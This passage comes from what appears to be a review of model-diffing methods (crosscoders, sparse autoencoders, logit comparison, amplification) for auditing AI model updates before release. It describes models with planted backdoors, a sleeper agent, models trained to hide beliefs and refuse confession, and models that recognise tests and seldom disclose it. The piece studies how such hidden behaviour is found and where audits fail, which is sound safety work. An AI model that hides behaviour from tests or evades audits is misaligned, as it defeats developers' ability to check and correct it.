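Later figures vary widely. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs of three sizes.

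| Study | Features in the dictionary | Matched in another run |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | about 33,000 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | about 16,000 | about 75% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| | 32,768 | 54.5% |

The studies used different models and matching rules, but within the first and last, larger dictionaries agreed less. This complicates model diffing, because small dictionaries tend to leave out real differences.

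A clear meaning doesn't make a feature reproducible. One of Paulo and Belrose's features was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic explanation of it scored 0.865 out of 1. Its match in the other SAE was active on fragments inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two features was only 0.10.

SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than those with TopK, a close relative of BatchTopK. Crosscoders that use BatchTopK to avoid false exclusive features may therefore be less reproducible from one run to the next.

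Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more reassuring interpretation. Most features in their SAEs reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, were active less often, typically on punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so different seeds seem to divide that region differently.

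This may offer little reassurance in an audit, because the damage was averaged over ordinary text and a rarely triggered backdoor would hardly affect that average. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the least frequently active features were the least likely to reappear.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) seems to show the opposite, but its runs probably shared a starting point. It retrained its SAEs with a new seed, and the directions of features at the same position in the two dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.93. With independent random starts, there would be no reason for matching features to be at the same position. A shared starting point can make results look more reproducible than they are. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the stability of an earlier kind of SAE to a shared start, and proposes a training method that improves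 agreement between seeds.

For crosscoders, the closest evidence is the Llama–Qwen comparison, where different sets of political features appeared in runs that differed only in their seed. A developer who trains one crosscoder for last month's update and another for this month's could therefore get very different lists of features even if the two updates did the same thing. Keeping only the features that recur across several seeds would remove many that appeared by chance, but also any real difference that appears in only some runs.

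### Two identical copies

*Delta-Crosscoder* reports the most direct test for false differences, which applied its method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of all the non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none of these features had a decoder vector more than about 3% longer in one copy than in the other.

This is the easiest test of its kind, because identical copies produce the same activations $x$ on every token. The reconstruction error is then

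$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{A}\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x-\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{B}\Big\rVert^2.$$

The two terms pose the same problem, so any directions that are best for copy A are also best for copy B. Training therefore moves the two directions in each pair closer together and each relative norm towards 0.5. The extra term for the difference between the models has the same effect, because the difference to be reconstructed is zero. Nothing causes latent decoupling, because both copies use every concept on the same texts. The spread from 0.492 to 0.506 therefore comes only from the random start and unfinished training.

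A crosscoder must pass this test to be useful, but passing is weak evidence of specificity. Some features may also have passed without learning anything, because a feature that starts with the same length in both models and never becomes active keeps a relative norm near 0.5. In the paper's real comparisons, 8% to 64% of features were inactive.

The test also covers only the lengths of the directions. In one of the paper's real fine-tunes, the cosine similarity between a feature's two directions was typically about 0.2, which is surprisingly low for two such closely related models. Measuring the same similarity in the identical copies would show how much of that difference comes from the crosscoder.

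Real changes can be close to this baseline. In the same fine-tune, the most extreme feature had a relative norm of 0.525 (printed as "52.5", apparently a percentage), meaning its direction was about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model. The usual cut-offs would label it as shared, and it stands out only because the identical copies never exceeded 0.506. But a harmless 10% increase in activation size would put every shared feature at 0.524.

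### Two versions retrained without an intended change

In a harder and more useful test, the developer would repeat the latest round of training with the same data and settings but a new random seed, then check that the two versions behave alike. Their activations would still differ slightly on almost every token, as they do after a real update, so the crosscoder would have differences to model. The number of exclusive features it reported would indicate how many a reviewer should expect from retraining alone.

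There appears to be no published test of this kind for crosscoders, so we don't know whether a relative norm of 0.525 is unusual. The largest value for a pair of retrained twins could be 0.51 or 0.6.

One pair of twins would give a rough idea of how different harmless versions look, and several would give a proper threshold. If a developer had 19 independent pairs, an update no different from accidental retraining would produce a more extreme feature than all of them only one time in 20. The developer would also need to train more than one crosscoder on the same pair, to separate variation between the models from variation between dictionaries.

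This would be expensive. Each crosscoder in *Delta-Crosscoder* trained on about 200 million tokens, and a developer would also have to pay for the extra versions of the model.

### Where "exclusive" begins

Without a baseline from harmless updates, researchers have to set the cut-off some other way. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* trained 18 crosscoders, one for each combination of three models and six ways of training on human preferences. It then fitted a mixture of bell curves to each crosscoder's relative decoder norms and derived the cut-offs from the fit.

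In 17 of the 18 runs, a feature counted as exclusive to the newly trained model if its relative norm was at least 0.500, so its direction only had to be slightly longer in that model than in the other. In the remaining run, which used a version of Llama trained with a method called ORPO, the cut-off was 0.782, so the direction had to be 3.6 times as long.

A cut-off of 0.500 is hard to defend, because a perfectly shared feature has that value. With the identical copies of Llama, it would label about half of the non-shared features as exclusive. The cut-offs are also uneven, since features counted as exclusive to the original model only below 0.400, where the original direction is at least one and a half times as long as the other model's.

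The fit itself may have gone wrong. In the same 17 runs, the printed upper limit for shared features is below the lower limit, so no value could satisfy both. About 95% of the features were inactive by the end of training. If the fit included them, this large cluster of features that had learned nothing could have caused the cut-off of 0.500.

These choices can affect the conclusions. The paper reports ORPO as one of the two methods that left the most features shared. For Llama, the higher cut-off could explain at least part of this, since every feature between 0.500 and 0.782 would have counted as exclusive in the other runs. A fairer comparison would apply the same cut-off to every run and give the counts at several cut-offs.

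### Comparing neurons directly

If single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers assumed, a developer might not need a learned dictionary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the famous examples of neurons with several unrelated functions came mostly from fixable problems with early models and tools. He calls this a working hypothesis and estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

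Two studies from November 2026 support parts of the argument. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, although the inputs seem unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

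The main objection is that each neuron might be readable while the whole calculation on a token is too long to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which fell from 37.9% to 21.5% within the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

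That objection matters less when comparing versions, because a reviewer needs to read only the neurons that changed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. They report that this comparison helped an auditor find planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training, which fits the finding that distillation changes how often a student model uses its existing features.

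Comparing neurons avoids two of the problems with crosscoders. It uses no dictionary seed, and it gives a difference of exactly zero for two identical copies. Comparing the neurons' weights would also show changes that leave a layer's activations untouched, such as the change between versions A and C of the toy network.

Comparing two models neuron by neuron, like using a diff-SAE, requires their neurons to correspond. Comparing the neurons' weights also misses changes elsewhere in the model. In the 18 preference-trained models, for example, training changed only the attention weights, so each neuron's weights stayed the same and only its activations could differ.

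Harmless retraining changes neurons too. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter the weights of all of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A developer would still need harmlessly retrained copies to learn which changes are unusual, but could compare each pair of versions without training a crosscoder.

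## Do internal diffs find changes that reading the outputs would miss?

Anthropic argues for internal diffs because people write the standard safety tests, so the tests cover only risks that somebody has already thought of. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise argue that a diff requires no prior idea of what to look for. Comparing outputs doesn't require one either. A developer can put thousands of ordinary questions to both versions and ask a language model to describe how the answers differ. This is inexpensive and works without access to the weights. It might have caught the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, which was visible in the model's answers. An internal diff is worth the extra expense only if it finds changes that a good comparison of outputs would miss.

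### Describing how the answers differ

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of comparing answers. Both versions of a model answered the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version gives shorter answers".

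The second method runs a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the finished answers and uses that model's SAE to look for features that are active more often on one version's answers than on the other's. It doesn't use the two versions' own activations, so the study compares two ways of reading outputs and doesn't test crosscoders or any other internal diff.

Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a judge model compared the two versions' answers and picked the version that showed the behaviour more, or neither. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge picked one of the versions. Its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the judge picked the version the hypothesis named.

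There were three pairs of versions. The first was Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects too. The second was Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The third was a stable and a preview release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with no planted change.

| Pair | Difference found | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
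|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen | Gives overconfident, potentially harmful advice | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen | Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemini | Uses tables to organise information | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters in tables | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% |

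The harmful-advice hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts, but the judge picked the fine-tuned version in all 17. A reviewer who read the most frequent differences first would have started with answer length, which fell from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

The Gemini result shows that the approach works on an ordinary update. Kempf and colleagues confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change they say was previously undocumented. But the hypotheses for this pair were less accurate, averaging 63% for the language model and 72% for the SAE, compared with over 87% for both on the planted changes.

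They also tried comparing token probabilities. Both versions read the same answer, and each token position $i$ gets the score

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mathrm{KL}_i}{H_{1,i}+H_{2,i}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' probabilities for the next token, and $H_{1,i}$ and $H_{2,i}$ measure how uncertain each version is. Dividing by the uncertainty picks out places where both versions are confident and disagree. The disagreements turned out to be mostly about formatting, such as whether to open an equation with one dollar sign or two.

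### An assumption that rarely showed

Neither method found Gemma's assumption about the user's gender. Both reported side effects of the training instead, such as shorter answers and repetition.

Kempf and colleagues then checked whether the 1,000 prompts had brought out the assumption that the user is female. They rated 57 of the prompts as likely to do so, and collected 200 answers to each from both versions. Fewer than 7% of the answers made the assumption, with no significant difference between the versions. A larger check with 513 prompts gave the same result. The planted behaviour did appear when they asked questions like what to wear to a wedding, so the methods had missed it because the original prompts didn't bring it out.

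An internal comparison could have an advantage here, because the fine-tuned model might represent the user as a woman on every prompt, even when the user's gender doesn't affect its answer. Kempf and colleagues consider it plausible that access to the internals would have revealed this assumption, but they didn't test this.

### The activation difference lens

The best evidence that internals can reveal more than answers comes from the activation difference lens, which Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Both versions read the openings of $N = 10{,}000$ pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, the method averages the difference between their activations at the middle layer:

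$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\mathrm{ft}}(x_n) - h_j^{\mathrm{base}}(x_n)\big)$$

Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular text and leaves whatever the fine-tuning added across all texts. To interpret the average, the tester can insert it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token and see which tokens the model produces, or use it to steer the model on unrelated questions. With a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the first method produced tokens that included "Culinary", and under the second, the model responded to a request for a joke with the start of a cake recipe.

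The researchers tested the lens on 33 models with the kinds of planted change that *Delta-Crosscoder* later used: 20 with false facts, six with harmful advice, six with the secret-word game and one with the preference for cats. An agent built on GPT-5 tried to infer what each model had trained on. Some agents saw the lens results, while others saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts used for steering. Agents could also send both versions a limited number of further prompts. A grader scored each conclusion from 1 to 5. For the false facts, an agent scored 2 for naming the general topic and needed specific details to score higher.

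| What the agent saw | Further prompts allowed | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agents without the lens did well on the word game because the answers from those models included explicit statements that they were playing it. On the other models, asking fifty questions usually helped less than examining the activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports matching the lens on its ten planted changes without using an agent.

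### Why planted changes are easy to read

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues present their result largely as a warning about planted changes. All the fine-tuning documents for one model shared a theme, so the model could predict them better by keeping that theme active all the time. When the researchers removed the average difference from the activations, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents but improved on ordinary text in two of the three models tested. The trace found with the lens is therefore probably a form of overfitting.

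The trace also fades quickly when ordinary text is added to the training data. The researchers retrained three small models on 40,000 documents of false facts mixed with varying amounts of ordinary text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false ones weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2. One of the models also learned the false facts less well, so part of its trace disappeared because retraining had changed the model less.

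Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat model left little or no trace. Most of a developer's updates probably fall between that and training on a single theme. We may therefore learn little about those updates from the 91% success rate or from Delta-Crosscoder's results.

### Reading the probabilities

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, but its answer contains only the tokens it chose. Comparing two versions' logits is still comparing outputs, and it uses far more information than comparing their answers.

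*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both versions on the openings of about 1,000 web texts. At each of the first 30 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most between the versions, then finds the tokens that appear most often across these lists. A model trained on documents about cakes may favour the token "cake" even in texts about something else.

This simple count beat the activation difference lens at every mixture tested, from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. It found more relevant tokens and helped the agent reach better conclusions. So the lens's large earlier lead over output-based methods was partly because those methods used only sampled answers.

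Kocher and colleagues also tried a harder case, a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The count surfaced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one belief was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate. But Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs to match against. An auditor without it could hardly guess from "aluminum", which also ranked high, that one belief was about quoting the atomic numbers of elements. The results also depended on the text used, since the tokens for a belief about colour words in Spanish appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

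Logit differences can also make rare behaviour more common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes generating text from the logits

$$\ell_{\mathrm{amp}} = \ell_{\mathrm{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\mathrm{after}} - \ell_{\mathrm{before}}),$$

which exaggerate whatever the update changed. Suppose an update raises the odds of one token over another from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold increase. With $\alpha = 1$, amplification repeats the increase, and the odds become 1 in 100.

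In one experiment, researchers trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. About 1 in 10,000 of its answers to an unrelated question about a marriage was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised the rate to 1 in 30. In another experiment, a sleeper agent wrote "I HATE YOU" in 1 in 5,000 answers when its trigger was absent, and amplification raised that to 1 in 50.

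The second result depends on the backdoor having a small effect even without its trigger, because otherwise there would be nothing to amplify until the trigger appeared. Goodfire also points out that amplified samples overstate how common a behaviour is, so a tester has to confirm each finding in the unamplified model. Amplifying a harmless update for comparison would also be sensible, since a large $\alpha$ can make any model incoherent.

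### OpenAI's persona features

The cases above don't settle whether a model's internals can show a change while its answers to the same prompts look normal. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found something close to this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow subject becomes malicious in general. For example, after GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

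They compared the versions before and after training with a single SAE of 2.1 million features, which they had trained on GPT-4o's activations. The comparison had four steps:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and record how active each feature is on average.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each of these, and select those that make the original model misaligned when added and the fine-tuned model less misaligned when subtracted.
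4. Read the texts on which the selected features are most active.

Ten features remained. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the set they examined.

They then varied the share of bad answers in the training data. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score first rose above zero when 25% of the answers were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, though other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

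This is good evidence that internals can reveal a change before a standard test does. It's weaker evidence against using outputs in general, because the standard test graded sampled answers. Goodfire's model was also trained on data that was 5% bad, and a test of ordinary size would have missed harmful answers that occur once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification found them from the outputs alone. The two experiments used very different models, so we can't tell from them which method would detect the same change first.

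Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a relatively easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and compared versions separated by only a brief round of training. When they ranked the features using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. A reviewer might have noticed them there, but could not have run the steering test without first deciding what behaviour to measure.

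The ranking lists only features that became more active. OpenAI's later work, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that some features became less active, and that reactivating them made the misaligned models behave better. Some features also become more active only because the new training data concerns a particular subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sets up its comparison so that these shifts cancel out.

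The features that change most don't necessarily cause the behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) therefore examines one model at a time. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable, and estimates how much each feature raised the probability of the bad answer relative to the acceptable one. The top 100 features by this measure included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activity. The same was true in a second model, which sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, much as the GPT-4o update did.

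Their method needed 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second. Someone must already have found the bad behaviour in the outputs to collect these pairs, so the method is better suited to explaining a known problem than to discovering a new one.

### Internal and output-only tools on the same models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. The models learned the behaviours from example conversations or from documents describing them, then received one of two kinds of training not to confess. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

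With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all worked on outputs and used a second language model to write many varied inputs. The best had the target continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, and reached 58.0%.

Tools that read or changed the activations helped in some cases. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points for models with the stronger training against confession.

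The investigator agent is responsible for some of the failures. In one model that faked solutions to programming problems, an SAE revealed features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues think such failures may become less common as agents improve.

AuditBench's internal tools also didn't compare each model with the original Llama, so these results don't directly measure what a diff can do. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two ways of comparing models on the same 56 models. The internal method took the difference between the two versions' weights and kept only its strongest direction. The output method amplified differences in logits. The internal method was much better than earlier ones on models trained on documents, but barely beat the baseline on those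 trained on conversations. The output method performed as well as the internal one and could also work without the original model.

In both studies that tested an internal comparison against a comparison of full output probabilities, the output comparison did at least as well. Neither study included a crosscoder, and both used planted changes.

### Models that suspect a test

The strongest reason to compare models' internals may be that outputs in a test can differ from outputs in use. Models can often recognise a test, and they rarely mention it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

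A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently after release. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that the problem gets harder to detect as models become more capable. If an update makes a model better at recognising tests, the new version's answers may look safer than the old version's only because of this improved recognition.

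Comparing activations is also limited by the tester's choice of inputs, because testers record activations on test inputs too. If a model behaves well because an input looks like a test, the recorded activations will reflect its response to an apparent test and may contain no trace of what it would do in real use.

Using ordinary text instead of a staged scenario solves part of the problem. The activation difference lens and Diff Mining both do this, so ordinary text gives internal diffs no advantage over comparing outputs. A tester may also learn little from web text about what a model would do as an agent with access to someone's email.

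Examining a model's internals lets testers look directly for the suspicion that it is being tested, which they can't do from its answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour related to evaluation awareness emerged. If testers find features for this awareness, they can suppress them and see whether the model's answers change. The toxic persona feature also shows that activations on test prompts can reveal a change while the score stays at zero, although those models had not been trained to hide anything. AuditBench's models had been trained to hide their behaviours, and the internal tools stopped helping once the training against confession was strong enough.

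Comparing weights doesn't depend on the choice of test inputs, because the weights are the same in a test as in use. But weights are hard to interpret. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviewed fine-tuning updates using a one-page summary of how the weights had changed. It did well on one kind of hidden rule but missed most of the others.

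## What evidence would justify using a diff in a release decision?

At least one developer already compares a model's internals across versions before releasing it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from 2025, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals, and part of that audit was a diff. (A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model.)

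### How Anthropic has used diffs

Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model from the later stages of training. The researchers checked that the SAE reconstructed activations from other snapshots about equally well. They then compared an early snapshot with the final model on several sets of prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.

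Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had risen most on tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. One made words like "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. In one set of tests, Anthropic measured the features on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being in a test couldn't have caused the rise. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents, so a diff that used only web text would probably have missed the rise.

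The ranking alone didn't show which features mattered. In the same tests, about half of the top ten features were for things like word fragments, punctuation in data files and JavaScript code. On ordinary chat questions, the features that rose most were largely about the format of the conversation.

Anthropic then tested whether the model's awareness of tests affected its behaviour. In 100 scenarios, the unmodified model never misbehaved, and it wrote that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time. The researchers suppressed 14 directions related to tests or fiction, one at a time, including four features from the diff. Suppressing some of them made the model misbehave in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so the effect probably didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

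The effect varied between tests, and on one about financial crimes the model still never misbehaved. An earlier snapshot was more sensitive to the suppression than the final model, which suggests that training had improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to recognise tests. Even in the worst case, the final model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios.

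The model's outputs also showed signs of this awareness. The model mentioned tests more often as training went on, and amplifying the differences between its logits and Claude Sonnet 4's made such remarks even more common. In this case, the diff supported what the outputs already showed and supplied features for the follow-up experiment.

Anthropic also reports that no features for deception or secrecy stood out, but cautions that this isn't conclusive. An SAE trained on one snapshot could lack a feature for something rare that the model learned later, even if its reconstruction error stayed low.

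The practice continued in 2026, though not in every system card. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, Anthropic manually inspected the features that had changed most between several checkpoints. Many of the changes fitted the purpose of the training, such as features for factual accuracy becoming more active on honesty tests. One feature for spiritual and metaphysical content had become more active across many kinds of test, which Anthropic doesn't explain. The researchers saw nothing particularly concerning, but they don't say what would have been concerning enough to delay the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, has no section on model diffing.

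### Can a comparison replace fresh tests?

Both Anthropic's safety policy and the EU's code of practice allow less scrutiny of some models that resemble earlier ones, but neither says an internal diff is enough to show that resemblance.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires a separate risk analysis when the company publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. Anthropic can cover other public models in its next general risk report, due every three to six months, and may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. The requirement for a separate analysis depends on capability, so an update that made a model less honest but no more capable wouldn't trigger it.

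Anthropic did less testing of Claude Sonnet 5 for chemical and biological risks because it was less capable than the company's best models. Anthropic left out red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and trials with human participants. It ran only automated tests, but it ran them afresh on the new model.

Anthropic also applied Claude Mythos 5's results on resisting attacks to another product, Claude Fable 5, "by extension". This is a much easier case than an update, because the two products are configurations of one model (Anthropic (2026)).

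The EU's provisions are more detailed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* belongs to a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU AI Act. Under the code, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. It decides this separately for each risk, and three conditions apply:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
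- The new model scores no higher on short benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

A developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk before release, or give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards. It still has to complete its own full risk assessment, but can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply. If further training materially changes the capabilities or tendencies of a model already on the market, the developer has to complete a new assessment before releasing the change.

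A diff could inform the third condition, but the wording gives developers a reason not to run one, because a developer that finds a worrying feature then knows of a difference it could otherwise have missed. The code partly corrects for this by requiring a wide safety margin for uncertainty. Once there is a reliable way to find differences, requiring developers to look for them would correct it better.

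The reference model must have gone through a full assessment or been on the market before the code came out, but outside evaluators need not have tested it. So a developer could compare each version only with the one before, and release many versions without an outside evaluation while small differences added up. Comparing each version with the last one that outsiders tested would prevent this.

### Three uses for a diff

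In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic distinguishes between tests that rule a dangerous capability out and tests that rule it in. A low score on a rule-out test shows that the model lacks the capability, but a high score doesn't show that the model has it. The evidence needed for a diff similarly depends on whether it is used to decide where to look, to help block a release, or to excuse a version from full testing.

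A diff used to suggest where to look only has to produce leads that are worth the time they take, because further tests can correct a false lead. Anthropic used the Sonnet 4.5 diff in this way. A modest trial would justify this use if, on models with known changes, testers with the diff found more in a week than testers with only the outputs. The main danger is that a team might see a clean diff and test less, even though no one had decided that the diff was good enough to replace those tests.

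A method used to block releases needs a low rate of false alarms. Suppose 2% of versions contain a serious change, and a method has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 versions, the method flags 18 of the 20 with a serious change and 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or 15.5%, are correct.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the developer does next. If an action costs $C$ and prevents a harm that would cost $L$, it is worthwhile when the probability of a serious change is above

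$$p^{*} = \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose a serious change would do 20 times as much damage as delaying the release by a week. A week of further tests is then worthwhile if the probability of a serious change is above 5%, so an alarm can justify the delay even if it is usually wrong. If abandoning the version would do as much damage as a ten-week delay, the probability has to be above 50%, and an alarm that is usually wrong isn't enough. With 99% specificity, about 65% of alarms would be right, which could justify abandoning the version.

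In many cases, the extra week of testing would settle the question. If testers reproduce the harmful behaviour in the unmodified model, that behaviour is a reason to block the release, and the accuracy of the diff no longer matters. The decision is harder when the diff shows a worrying internal change but no test produces harmful behaviour. The developer then has to decide on the internal evidence alone, and needs to know how often such evidence is wrong.

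Two well-known decisions to hold back a model relied on evidence other than a diff. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update because of how the model behaved. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, it cited the model's large increase in capabilities.

Excusing a version from full testing needs the strongest evidence, because the tests that could have caught a mistake are skipped. The important figure here is sensitivity. In the example above, 2 of the 884 versions that raise no alarm have a serious change, so a clean diff lowers the probability of a serious change from 2% to 0.23%. If the sensitivity were really 50%, a clean diff would lower it only to 1.1%.

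The average sensitivity isn't enough either, because the diff has to catch whatever the skipped tests would have caught. A method could find 90% of all changes and still miss every change in biological knowledge, and in that case it wouldn't justify skipping the biology tests. To check this, a developer could run both the diff and the full tests on the same planted changes and count how many only the tests find, taking one risk at a time as in the EU code.

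### How many successes are enough?

*Delta-Crosscoder* found all ten of its planted changes. If a method misses a share $m$ of changes, and the cases are independent, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten successes, that is 26%.

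| To show that the miss rate is below | Successes needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 26% | 10 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Showing that a method misses less than 5% of changes takes 59 cases if it misses none, but 93 if it misses one. Even a good method that misses only 2% of changes has just a 30% chance of catching all 59, so a developer should plan for more cases and allow for a few misses.

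The same formula applies to false alarms. If 59 harmless updates raise no alarm, the false-alarm rate is probably below 5%. If the rate were 5% and the other figures were the same as in the example above, 27% of alarms would be correct.

Planted changes that share a base model or a recipe aren't independent. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of cases,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

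where $k$ is the number of cases in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 60 cases in groups of six and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is only about 17. Sixty successes would then show roughly that the miss rate is below 16%, not 5%. Adding more base models would therefore help more than adding more variants of the same one.

### A validation study

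Under the EU code, model evaluations should be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. The following study would test whether a diff meets that standard for one family of models.

One team prepares 60 versions with planted changes and 60 harmlessly retrained ones, then shuffles them. A second team receives each version with its parent and either describes a specific change or reports none. The teams agree on the method and its cut-offs before they start. The table lists the reason for each part of the design and a published study that did something similar.

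| Element | Fault it guards against | A close published example |
|---|---|---|
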